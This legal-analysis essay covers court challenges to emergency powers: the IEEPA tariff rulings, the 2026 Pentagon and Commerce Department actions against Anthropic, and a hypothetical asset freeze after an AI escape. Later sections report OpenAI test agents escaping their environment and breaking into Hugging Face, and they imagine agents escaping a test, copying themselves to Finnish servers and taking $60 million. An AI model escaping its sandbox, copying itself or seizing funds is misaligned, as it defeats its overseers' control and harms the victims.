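The Supreme Court affirmed the trade court's 2025 judgment on a different ground, so it did not affirm the trade court's ruling on review, though future lawyers may cite it that way. The appeals court had likewise affirmed Garrity's Nicaragua ruling on a different ground. Two trial courts have now reached opposite conclusions about judicial review of IEEPA findings, and no higher court has chosen between them.

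### From facts to words

The challengers had good reason to argue about what the words of the law meant. For forty years, courts had accepted a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a law means. It left in place the more deferential rules for reviewing an agency's findings of fact.

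*Loper Bright* concerned agencies, not the President, but the U.S. Court of International Trade cited it when it said that it would interpret section 1701 with the usual tools for reading statutes. This approach favors a challenger who can turn a factual complaint into a question about what a word means. A challenger who argues that tariffs will not stop fentanyl is asking the judge to second-guess the President's strategy. It is safer to argue that applying pressure does not "deal with" a threat, because judges routinely interpret the words of a statute.

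The challengers' second argument about the statute's language relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress before the executive uses a power of vast economic or political significance. The government said that the tariffs would cut the national deficit by $4 trillion and had helped to secure trade deals worth up to $15 trillion. It cited these figures to show how much the country would lose without the tariffs, but Roberts treated them as evidence of how much power the President was claiming.

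The government asked for an exception for emergency laws, arguing that Congress writes them broadly because it cannot foresee what will happen. Roberts replied that the Court had already rejected this argument in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), when it refused to let the Biden administration cancel $430 billion of student debt under an emergency law. He thought emergency powers called for more caution, and pointed to the many IEEPA emergencies still in force.

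Kavanaugh agreed that the tariffs were a major question but thought Congress had authorized them clearly enough. He also argued that the major questions doctrine does not apply to foreign affairs, where Congress deliberately gives Presidents room to act. One of his examples was *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), in which the Court allowed the government to detain an American citizen as a Taliban fighter under a law that authorized military force but did not mention detention.

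Roberts had only three votes for applying the doctrine to this emergency. Kagan and the justices who joined her thought it unnecessary, and the dissenters thought it did not apply. Roberts himself stressed that the President has no independent peacetime power over tariffs, but accepted that Presidents have some independent power in other areas of foreign affairs. A government defending an asset freeze would argue that the doctrine therefore does not cover sanctions on a foreign enemy.

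### Why a freeze gains little

The owner of a frozen account mostly cannot use the argument that defeated the tariffs. IEEPA does not mention tariffs, but it expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" the transfer or withdrawal of property in which a foreigner has an interest, and "block" property during an investigation. The U.S. Supreme Court contrasted these powers with taxation and cited, as an example of normal practice, a 1995 order that prohibited transactions with people who threatened the Middle East peace process.

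Past practice also favors the government. Roberts thought it significant that no President had used IEEPA for tariffs in almost half a century, whereas Presidents have used it to freeze assets since the first emergency in 1979. A judge would have trouble calling an ordinary freeze a new or surprising use of the law.

Kavanaugh complained that the majority's reading led to an odd result, in which a President could ban every import from China but could not charge a one-dollar tariff on any of them. The same is now true of freezes. The President could use IEEPA to order a bank to stop all withdrawals from Marlin's account, but not to put a 1 per cent tax on them. The ruling protects Congress's power to tax, but it does not protect Marlin from a freeze, which is the harsher measure.

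An unusual freeze might still raise a question about what the statute's words cover. The majority said it was not defining the full limits of the power to regulate imports. If a President froze the assets of an entire industry because a few foreign investors held shares in it, a challenger could argue that the President was reading "any interest" more broadly than Congress intended. Judge Easterbrook's broad reading of "interest" in the Global Relief case would be an obstacle, but it binds only the courts in his circuit. Marlin is a single foreign-owned company with one account, so it could not make this argument and could only dispute whether there were any saboteurs.

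### The replacement tariffs

Kavanaugh predicted that the ruling might make little difference, because other laws would support most of the same tariffs. In his words, the Court had decided that Trump "checked the wrong statutory box". One alternative he listed was Section 122, which Trump turned to after he lost. It allows a surcharge of up to 15 per cent on imports when the country has "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. The surcharge can last no more than 150 days unless Congress extends it.

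The balance of payments records a country's dealings with the rest of the world, including trade, income and investment. Its total is always zero, so a "deficit" must mean a shortfall in some part of it. In 2025 the U.S. Court of International Trade treated a trade deficit as one such shortfall and said that tariffs in response to it belonged under Section 122, so the government seemed able to use that law for them.

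On 7 May 2026, the trade court nevertheless ruled two to one against the new tariffs, with Judge Timothy Stanceu dissenting. The majority accepted as true every fact the President had stated, but found that those facts did not describe a balance-of-payments deficit as Congress used the phrase in 1974.

The phrase grew out of a currency crisis. Until 1971 the United States promised to exchange foreign governments' dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, and other currencies had fixed values against the dollar. As dollars accumulated abroad, the United States no longer had enough gold to cover them. Nixon imposed his surcharge in response, and Congress passed Section 122 three years later.

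This method would help Marlin only if the President's order blamed the dredging crew. If the order blamed foreign saboteurs, a judge who accepted every stated fact would have to accept that saboteurs were responsible.

The second ruling also gave much narrower relief. It covered only three importers, whereas the 2025 ruling had cancelled the IEEPA tariffs for everyone. The Federal Circuit suspended the second ruling on 11 June, five weeks after the decision, and the Section 122 tariffs reached their time limit in July. An appeal could still affect refunds and any President who later wants to use Section 122, but it could no longer prevent importers from having to pay the surcharge while it was in force.

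Goods worth $800 or less can normally enter the country duty-free, but in April 2025 Trump also used IEEPA to end this exemption for goods from China. The legal issue differs slightly from the one in *Learning Resources*, because removing an exemption can expose a parcel to duties that Congress has set. The government can argue that this is regulation, while an importer can respond that they still have to pay a tax. The dispute over low-value imports continued after the Supreme Court's decision and led to a separate ruling on 13 August 2026.

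### Paying while the courts decide

The trade court ruled on the first tariffs in six weeks, whereas the first judgment in Canada took 23 months. But because of the stay, importers kept paying for almost nine more months. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, the tariffs on Chinese goods from the drug emergency had been in force for more than a year. Kavanaugh warned that the government might have to refund billions of dollars, some of it to importers who had already passed the cost on to their customers. At the hearing, the lawyers and justices had discussed how the refund process could be a "mess".

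Importers can recover tariffs they should not have paid, and many could keep trading while they waited. A company whose account was frozen throughout a nine-month stay might fail before it got its money back.

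## 2026: security findings against an AI company

A week after the Supreme Court struck down the IEEPA tariffs, the Trump administration declared Anthropic, the American AI developer that makes the Claude models, a danger to national security. Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's action, leading to four court rulings within seven months. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company chose not to sue.

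Both measures relied on an official's claim that something was dangerous, though neither froze any money. The Pentagon case tested three of the five questions in the Marlin Survey example: whether the danger was of the kind the statute describes, whether the measure fitted the danger, and whether the stated reason was the real one. The Commerce directive raised the questions of whether there was a danger at all and whether the measure fitted it.

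### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible.

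According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree on 24 February 2026. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The designation would treat the company as a danger to national security, while compelling supply would treat it as essential to national security.

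Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, calling it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", ordered the designation, and announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

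### Two statutes

Hegseth signed the formal findings on 3 March under two laws. The first, section 3252 of the military code, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military information systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it. The definition in the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), refers to "any person" rather than an adversary and covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

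Under both laws, Hegseth found that excluding Anthropic was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Under FASCSA, he also found an "urgent national security interest" in acting immediately. These required findings give a judge more to check than IEEPA, which does not make the President consider less intrusive measures.

The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's limits. He also cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

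Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit. In its brief there, Anthropic (2026) said it received the determination on 19 March, ten days after suing.

### The rulings in California

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled first, on 26 March. To rule on a preliminary injunction, she had to decide whether Anthropic was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, she noted that the government had never before used the supply-chain label against an American company. She wrote that the record "strongly suggests" the stated reasons were pretextual (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). Her order blocked the President's directive, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. But it left the Pentagon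 free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Lin, 2026).

On 27 August Lin made the ruling final by summary judgment, which a court grants when the parties do not genuinely dispute any important fact. Anthropic's main constitutional claim was that the government had punished it for its speech. This kind of claim gives a challenger an advantage that the plaintiffs in *Trump v. Hawaii* lacked. Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment, the government cannot simply offer a plausible lawful reason and must prove that it would have acted the same way without that motive.

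The Pentagon argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company a top-secret security clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and Michael's memo then treated the company's public statements as a reason to distrust it.

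Marlin's owner could bring a similar claim over his advertisements against the President. But Lin had to distinguish a 2026 appeals court ruling against a federal employees' union, where the hostile remarks appeared in talking points issued with an executive order and the order itself gave a legitimate security reason. Lin's case was different because Trump and Hegseth had put their insults in the orders themselves. The owner's claim would be harder to win if the President kept such insults out of the freeze order.

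Lin also reviewed the designation under the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious standard and, citing the census case, found signs of pretext:

- Michael completed his memo one business day after Hegseth had publicly ordered the designation.
- On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote only about the risk from updates.
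- On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

Lin said she would have reached the same result without the email. Anthropic had the email because Michael sent it to the company. Marlin has never negotiated with OFAC, so it would need a judge's help to get anything comparable.

Lin also had to consider a technical claim about an AI system. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down Claude once the model is running on military systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no evidence against this and stopped arguing that the company could interfere during an operation. It had also filed its whole record publicly, so Lin did not have to weigh secret evidence. Her ruling shows that a judge can reject an unsupported security claim about AI,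 but the case was much easier than one in which government experts dispute the company's account or give their evidence in secret.

Lin held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an "adversary". The Pentagon had also broken the required procedure. It asserted that milder measures were unavailable but discussed none, and its risk assessment came from Michael instead of the intelligence official specified in its regulations. The government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

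Lin ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. That part of the ruling would be less help to a company whose assets were frozen, because she accepted that the risk of money leaving the country can justify a freeze without notice.

Lin relied on *Dalton v. Specter*, the naval shipyard case, to reject Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his powers. The loss had little practical effect, because she could still use free-speech and due-process grounds to stop agencies from carrying out his directive.

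### The rulings in Washington

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of military purchasing during an active conflict, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. A court that weighed the interests this way in a freeze case would rarely release the money while the case was pending, because most freezes also hurt a single company or person.

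On 25 September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one. Under FASCSA, the court must set aside a designation that is arbitrary or lacks substantial support in the record. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for this one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic was "manipulating" Claude's design by training it to refuse certain tasks. He said the company's "noble intentions" did not matter, because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected the free-speech and due-process claims.

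Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions does not pose the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since section 3252 has a narrower definition. That explains part of the difference, but the judges also drew different conclusions from similar facts. Lin gave weight to the Pentagon's testing and its control over when to install a new model. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests. Lin had considered one of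 these refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had fixed the problem.

The two courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting without notice, while the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's finding. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate danger.

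Katsas's reading has some support in the text, because Congress left the word "adversary" out of FASCSA's definition. But AI developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests, so his reading could cover almost any developer. Joel Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He agrees with Lin that national security cannot end judicial review, but argues that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it does less to explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

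Both results remain in force. Lin's injunction blocks the government-wide ban, but the Pentagon can still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government "only had to win once". An official who expects a claim of pretext can cite two statutes, and the target then has to defeat the action under each.

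### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June 2026, within days of the public release of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals from using the model. Fable 5 was a version of Anthropic's more powerful Mythos 5 with added safeguards, and the controls covered both models. The department cited reports that users could override Fable's safeguards and use it to create cyber threats. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq (2026), the company had 90 minutes to comply, and the order was the first use of American export controls to restrict foreign access to an advanced AI model.

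Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones, so it switched the affected models off worldwide. The department let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited group of vetted users on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic had worked with the government on the problem instead of suing.

A judge could have asked whether the reported methods of overriding the safeguards worked, and whether they worked equally well on rival models. Independent testers could have checked both. The ban's fit with the threat was also doubtful, because excluding users by nationality does nothing to stop an American hacker. But officials may have had intelligence about particular foreign users, and a narrower order might have let those users keep their access.

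One customer, a legal technology company called Legion with staff in Canada, sued over the directive, saying that the loss of access had significantly affected its business. Since the controls have ended, the government can argue that the case is moot. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most decisions made under it from review under the APA, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or went beyond the statute. That makes it hard to dispute the evidence.

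### Heath's argument, and the case for acting quickly

Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. Officials could take up to 30 days to review a model. The order said the scheme was voluntary and created no licensing requirement.

In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (8 June 2026), J. Benton Heath argued that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass both ordinary rulemaking and accountability to the courts. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, answers comments and leaves a record that a judge can review. A voluntary request involves none of this, and a developer that agrees to delay a model has no order to challenge, even if it agreed because it feared something worse.

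The Fable directive, which came four days after Heath's article, supports his concern. Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model and still faced export controls. According to Mondaq, the Commerce Department increasingly uses "is informed" letters, which tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular product and can change what it may sell without any public rule. But Heath's argument doesn't apply equally to every measure. The Pentagon designation was also a discretionary decision about one company, and it reached two courts within days. Anthropic had a strong reason to sue the Pentagon, which had imposed a permanent exclusion, and less reason to fight Commerce while the two sides were close to a solution.

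The main arguments for discretionary measures are speed and flexibility. If a new model helps people break into computer systems, a department cannot spend months writing a rule while they use it. AI agents did break into outside organizations' systems during 2026. Publishing the evidence could also teach more people how to override the safeguards. Officials can correct a mistake quickly, as Commerce did when it lifted the controls after 18 days, while Congress might take years to amend a bad statute.

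Alan Raul (2026), in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law*, argues that Congress itself should set the rules for advanced AI. He had signed a brief supporting Anthropic, but his proposal does not depend on who was right in that dispute. Congress could let officials restrict a model within hours but require them to justify the decision to a judge soon afterwards. Lin issued her first order 17 days after Anthropic sued. Even at that speed, a court would have ruled on the Fable controls only about a day before they ended.

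## How a challenge to an AI loss-of-control freeze would run

By early December 2026, no President had frozen money because an AI system had escaped human control, and Congress had not passed a law for that purpose. So both the owner of a frozen account and the government would have to borrow arguments from the cases about charities, tariffs and Anthropic.

### What the law reaches now

The AI bills before Congress in 2026 dealt mostly with the systems themselves. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to restrict or shut down a system after a "covered incident". One such incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill contains no power to block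 bank accounts. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Frontier Act, another House bill from July, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its summary of the bill mentions no asset freeze. Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency, but only the President has the power to do that, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*.

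Some governors may already have more power over property than these bills would give the federal government. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, notes that many state emergency laws cover any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and many let a governor commandeer private property. A governor's freeze would be easier to challenge than a federal one, because *Sterling v. Constantin*, the Texas oil case, let a federal court examine the facts behind a governor's emergency measures.

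A President would have to rely on IEEPA, which requires a threat whose source is wholly or substantially outside the United States. Many AI accidents would fail that test. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing inside its own research environment broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The threat came from an American company's computers, although the defense involved one foreign element. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face ended the attack with help from a Chinese open-weight model, which anybody can download and run.

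But a President can describe a threat to suit the statute. If escaped agents had copied themselves to rented servers in other countries, or sold stolen passwords to foreign buyers, the President could say in the order that a substantial part of the threat was abroad. A court that only compared the order with the statute would probably accept this.

The President might not need a new finding. In 2015 President Obama declared an emergency over cyberattacks and blocked the property of people responsible for them or materially supporting them. As long as Presidents keep renewing that emergency, OFAC could try to apply it to an escaped AI system. The account holder would answer that IEEPA requires a new declaration for a new threat, and that a program acting against its maker's wishes is a different threat from a foreign hacker.

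IEEPA also requires a foreign interest in the property. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section allows control of bank transfers only "to the extent that" they involve an interest of a foreign country or its nationals. An AI system is not a national of any country, so the government would have to find a foreign person with an interest in the account, such as an investor, a customer or a thief. That might not take long, because foreign recipients of charity counted as having an interest in the Global Relief case.

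### Code that nobody owns

The closest American ruling about software concerned Tornado Cash, a program that mixes many users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders cannot easily trace it. North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. OFAC designated Tornado Cash in August 2022 and treated its "smart contracts", programs that run automatically on a public ledger, as property it could block. Six users sued, including Tyler Almeida, who had used the program to donate to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift to him.

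In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) ruled for the users. IEEPA lets the President block "property", and Willett held that something is property only if it can be owned. In 2020 the developers had permanently given up control of at least twenty of the contracts, and since then nobody had been able to change or remove the code or keep anyone else from using it. OFAC argued that its regulations define property to include "contracts" and "services" of any nature. Willett replied that everything on OFAC's list was something a person could own. He called the agency's worries about money laundering "undeniably legitimate" but left any change in the law to Congress.

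In most cases, *Van Loon* would not stop a freeze on an escaped AI system, even though such a system sounds a lot like a program that no one controls. The developers of Tornado Cash gave up control for good, while the operators of a runaway system have only failed to stop it so far. The system still runs on computers whose owners can switch them off. Its developer may also own a copyright in the code, and OFAC's list of property includes copyrights, which Willett distinguished from the ownerless contracts. The law firm BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* similarly suggests that the reasoning would not cover networks over which someone keeps control. The strongest case for applying *Van Loon* would be an AI system that had put unchangeable programs on a public ledger, but even then the government could try to block the coins that passed through them, since people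 can own coins.

Freezing an AI system's assets might achieve little, because a freeze works only if a bank or an exchange obeys it. If the only copy of the password to a cryptocurrency wallet sits inside a runaway program, there is no bank to instruct. Willett noticed this problem with Tornado Cash, where the sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. So a freeze aimed at an AI system would mainly affect people and companies with ordinary accounts.

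### Who could sue over money an AI system holds

The software could not sue. The plaintiffs in *Van Loon* were users who had lost access to a service, and a challenge to an AI freeze would also need a person or company that had lost something. The developer could sue if the agents had been spending from its account. So could customers whose money the agents managed, or victims who could trace stolen funds to a frozen account. A creditor could also try, though Dames & Moore lost its attachments on Iranian property.

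Some owners may hesitate to challenge a freeze because, to recover the money, a company would have to say that the account was its own. That would also be evidence that it ran the system the government is calling dangerous. A company facing an investigation might prefer to lose the account. If nobody claims the money, no court will review that freeze.

Al Haramain, the Oregon charity, could not dispute the listing of its own director because he had not joined the lawsuit. If OFAC listed an escaped AI system as an "entity" and then listed a company for supporting it, the government could argue that the company likewise may not contest the first listing. The software could not join the case to contest it either. A court might well reject the government's argument, because Tornado Cash's users were able to challenge the listing of something they did not own. The trial court in that case had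 ruled that a program and its loose community of users can be a "person" or "entity" that OFAC may list, but Willett did not decide the question.

### A real escape, stretched to cover a rival

Larkfield is an imaginary company in Oakland, California, whose AI agents pay invoices for small businesses. A Norwegian fund owns a fifth of it. Larkfield's main competitor is Brightwater, whose chief executive is a friend of the President. Larkfield could survive for about 30 days without access to its bank accounts.

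**Day 0.** Brightwater's AI agents have escaped from a test, copied themselves onto rented servers in Finland and taken $60 million from three American banks. The President declares an emergency and orders a freeze on the assets of anyone who has "materially supported" an uncontrolled AI system. That evening OFAC blocks Larkfield's accounts, but not Brightwater's, while it investigates. It gives no reason, but its file records that Larkfield rents servers from the same Finnish company the agents used, as thousands of other businesses do.

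**Day 1.** The bank blocks everything, including the money for Friday's wages. The U.S. Code gives the bank immunity and treats its compliance as "a full acquittance and discharge" of what the bank owed Larkfield, to the extent that the order prevented payment. Larkfield therefore has to sue officials, and could not collect its losses from the bank even if it later proved the freeze unlawful.

**On day 3**, Larkfield still has no answer from OFAC to its request for a licence to pay its staff. It sues in San Francisco and asks for a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that a judge can make within hours or days. Its location helps, because the appeals court that covers California held in the Al Haramain case that OFAC needed a warrant before freezing an American organization's assets, and OFAC did not get one for Larkfield's. The government answers that software can move money in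 seconds and a warrant takes longer. It cites Global Relief, in which the judges saw no right to a hearing before a freeze, and the D.C. Circuit's order of April 2026, which treated harm to Anthropic as "relatively contained".

Larkfield also says that no foreigner has an interest in its American bank balance. The Norwegian fund owns shares, and shareholders do not own a company's cash. The government cites Judge Easterbrook's broad reading of "interest", which does not bind a judge in California.

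**Day 6.** Government lawyers hand the judge a classified file that Larkfield cannot see, as the *Holy Land* and *Global Relief* rulings allow. Larkfield asks for an unclassified summary or for a lawyer with a security clearance to read the file. *Al Haramain* and *KindHearts* suggest the government may have to allow one or the other. A cleared lawyer would be less useful here than in a case about donations because the important pages may be server logs. Larkfield would also need a cleared engineer, and finding one could take another week.

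**Day 12.** The judge makes a first ruling. She has no doubt that the agents escaped, and OFAC only has to show that it is investigating Larkfield. She would probably leave the freeze in place, order OFAC to state its reasons, and require it to license wages and rent. That would keep Larkfield in business for a while without requiring her to address the emergency. She could cite *KindHearts*, where the judge found OFAC's limits on legal fees arbitrary. She might instead release all the assets because OFAC had no warrant, but that is less likely, because neither *Al Haramain* nor *KindHearts* led directly to the release of the money.

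On day 25, OFAC replaces the investigation with a designation and puts more evidence in the file, as the Global Relief and Holy Land rulings allow. The lawsuit largely starts again. Larkfield now has a stronger legal position because OFAC has to defend an actual conclusion under the APA. If OFAC's main evidence is still the Finnish server company, the case looks like Xiaomi's, where the judge gave little weight to an award that 500 other people had also received. Larkfield would probably win on that file, though more likely in month three than in month one.

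Brightwater's friendship with the President would not add much to the challenge. *Trump v. Hawaii* helps the government here, and Larkfield is unlikely to have emails like those in the census case. OFAC also froze the competitor's assets and left alone the company whose agents took the money. That would be a strong argument in Britain under *Bank Mellat*, but an American judge could treat it only as evidence that the decision was arbitrary.

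If Larkfield wins, the government asks for a stay while it appeals. It argues that money released now may be impossible to recover, whereas the court can always release frozen money later. Judges tend to find that persuasive. In the tariff litigation, a stay lasted until the Supreme Court ruled, almost nine months after the first judgment. An order that releases only money for wages and rent would be much easier to defend on appeal than one that unblocks every account.

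### An escape that never happened

In the other version of the case, Brightwater's agents never left their test. One bank's own software sent a batch of payments to Finland twice. A White House adviser who has wanted to act against Larkfield for months tells the President that a runaway AI took the money. The President signs the same order.

Days 0 to 2 pass as before. The bank receives an order that looks lawful and obeys it. Larkfield knows only that it did nothing wrong, which would also be true if the escape were real, so it cannot tell that the escape is fictional.

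On day 3, Larkfield's lawyers have to decide what to deny. If they say there was no escape, the government will call the emergency a political question. Garrity's Nicaragua ruling and McFadden's border wall ruling both support that argument. Larkfield can reply with the trade court's 2025 ruling that judges may review the conditions in section 1701. None of these rulings binds the judge in San Francisco.

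The safer argument is that OFAC has no evidence connecting Larkfield to any escape. If there was no escape, there can be no genuine evidence of a connection, so the judge could free the money without ruling on the emergency. The Texas oil case supports this approach. But an official willing to invent an escape may also be willing to fabricate a memo about who helped.

**Day 6.** The classified file contains an intelligence summary that repeats the adviser's claim, with a note that technical analysis is continuing. Larkfield can object that IEEPA's provision on secret evidence covers decisions to block property, not the finding of a threat. The text supports this objection, but it would probably make no difference, because the government would say it is offering the summary to justify blocking Larkfield.

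On day 12, the judge's first ruling would probably be the same as in the real escape, keeping the freeze in place but allowing money for wages. She has only the official account of the escape. She may notice that the government has produced no server logs, but its explanation that its analysts are still working is believable this early.

On **day 20**, the bank finds its mistake and tells its regulator. If Larkfield learns of this, its case becomes stronger, because a signed admission by the bank is close to the "obvious mistake" of the Chastleton case. The admission would also damage the government's credibility on everything else. The administration could rewrite the order around the *risk* of an escape, much as it reworked the entry ban until one version survived. Or it could quietly unblock Larkfield and argue that the lawsuit is moot.

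Either way, Larkfield would probably get its money back once the bank's admission was public. Most likely, OFAC would back down or a court would rule that the file on Larkfield contains too little evidence. A ruling that the President's emergency was false is the least likely, since no American court has yet ruled that way under IEEPA. All this depends on a bank voluntarily admitting an embarrassing mistake within three weeks. If the bank keeps quiet, Larkfield faces the same slow argument over the file as in the real escape, and the government can keep adding to the file.

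### What a judge could have known in the first week

The Hugging Face break-in shows that establishing the facts can take a long time even when no government official is lying. According to OpenAI, its agents reached the public internet on 8 July 2026 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

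Hugging Face did not publish a technical reconstruction until 27 July. On 29 July, Forlini (2026) compared the two companies' disclosures in her headline, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected the length of the attack and its description of the data involved, and on 30 July corrected its account of the role of outside parties.

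The first independent account appeared on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their 91-page account on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had requested the analysis and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July.

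Suppose a President had frozen accounts on 17 July and blamed foreign hackers. The finding would have been false, but no one outside OpenAI could have shown that to a judge that week, and OpenAI had not yet made the connection to an AI system. If the President had blamed a runaway AI system instead, the finding would have been true, but he could not have proved it. A judge who demanded solid proof in the first week would therefore have blocked the true finding, but requiring no proof would have meant accepting the false one.

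By 21 July a judge would have had OpenAI's admission, which would have been strong evidence against the foreign-hacker story. But OpenAI was the company responsible and had its own reasons to explain itself quickly. Larkfield cannot count on a similar admission, because the company with the logs in its case is Brightwater, which benefits from the freeze and may not want to contradict the President.

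The escape that never happened is even harder to disprove. An engineer can show that an agent broke into a server by pointing to the traces it left, but to show that no agent ever escaped from a test, Larkfield would need Brightwater's complete records for the period and a reason to believe nobody had edited them. In the undersea cable example, Marlin Survey could at least send someone to look at the cable.

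### Thirty days of cash

Larkfield's other problem is time. The five cases below are among the best-known challenges to measures of this sort. The day counts run from the measure to the first ruling on whether it was lawful, or probably lawful.

| Case | Measure | First ruling | Days | Did the measure freeze accounts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 6 August 2020 | 27 September 2020 | 52 | No |
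| Xiaomi | 14 January 2021 | 12 March 2021 | 57 | No |
| IEEPA tariffs | 1 February 2025 (drugs); 2 April 2025 (worldwide) | 28 May 2025 | 116; 56 | No |
| Canadian convoy | 15 February 2022 | 23 January 2024 | 707 | Yes, for days |
| KindHearts | 19 February 2006 | 18 August 2009 | 1,276 | Yes, throughout |

In every case, a company with 30 days of cash would have run out before the first ruling. The freeze makes this worse because it covers the cash too. The companies that won quickly could still pay their lawyers, while KindHearts had to ask OFAC for permission to use its own money.

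But the figures overstate the courts' share of the delay. KindHearts did not sue until 2008, more than two years after the freeze. The TikTok count starts from Trump's order, but the Commerce Department did not issue the ban itself until 18 September, nine days before the ruling. The importers sued on 14 April 2025 and had a judgment 44 days later. In Canada the government had already lifted the measures, which made the case much less urgent.

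Anthropic did better than any of them, winning its first order 23 days after Hegseth signed the formal findings against it. So a company could get a ruling within 30 days if it sues at once, has good lawyers and evidence in hand, and draws an alert judge. It helped Anthropic that officials had put their hostility in writing and that the company was still free to spend its money.

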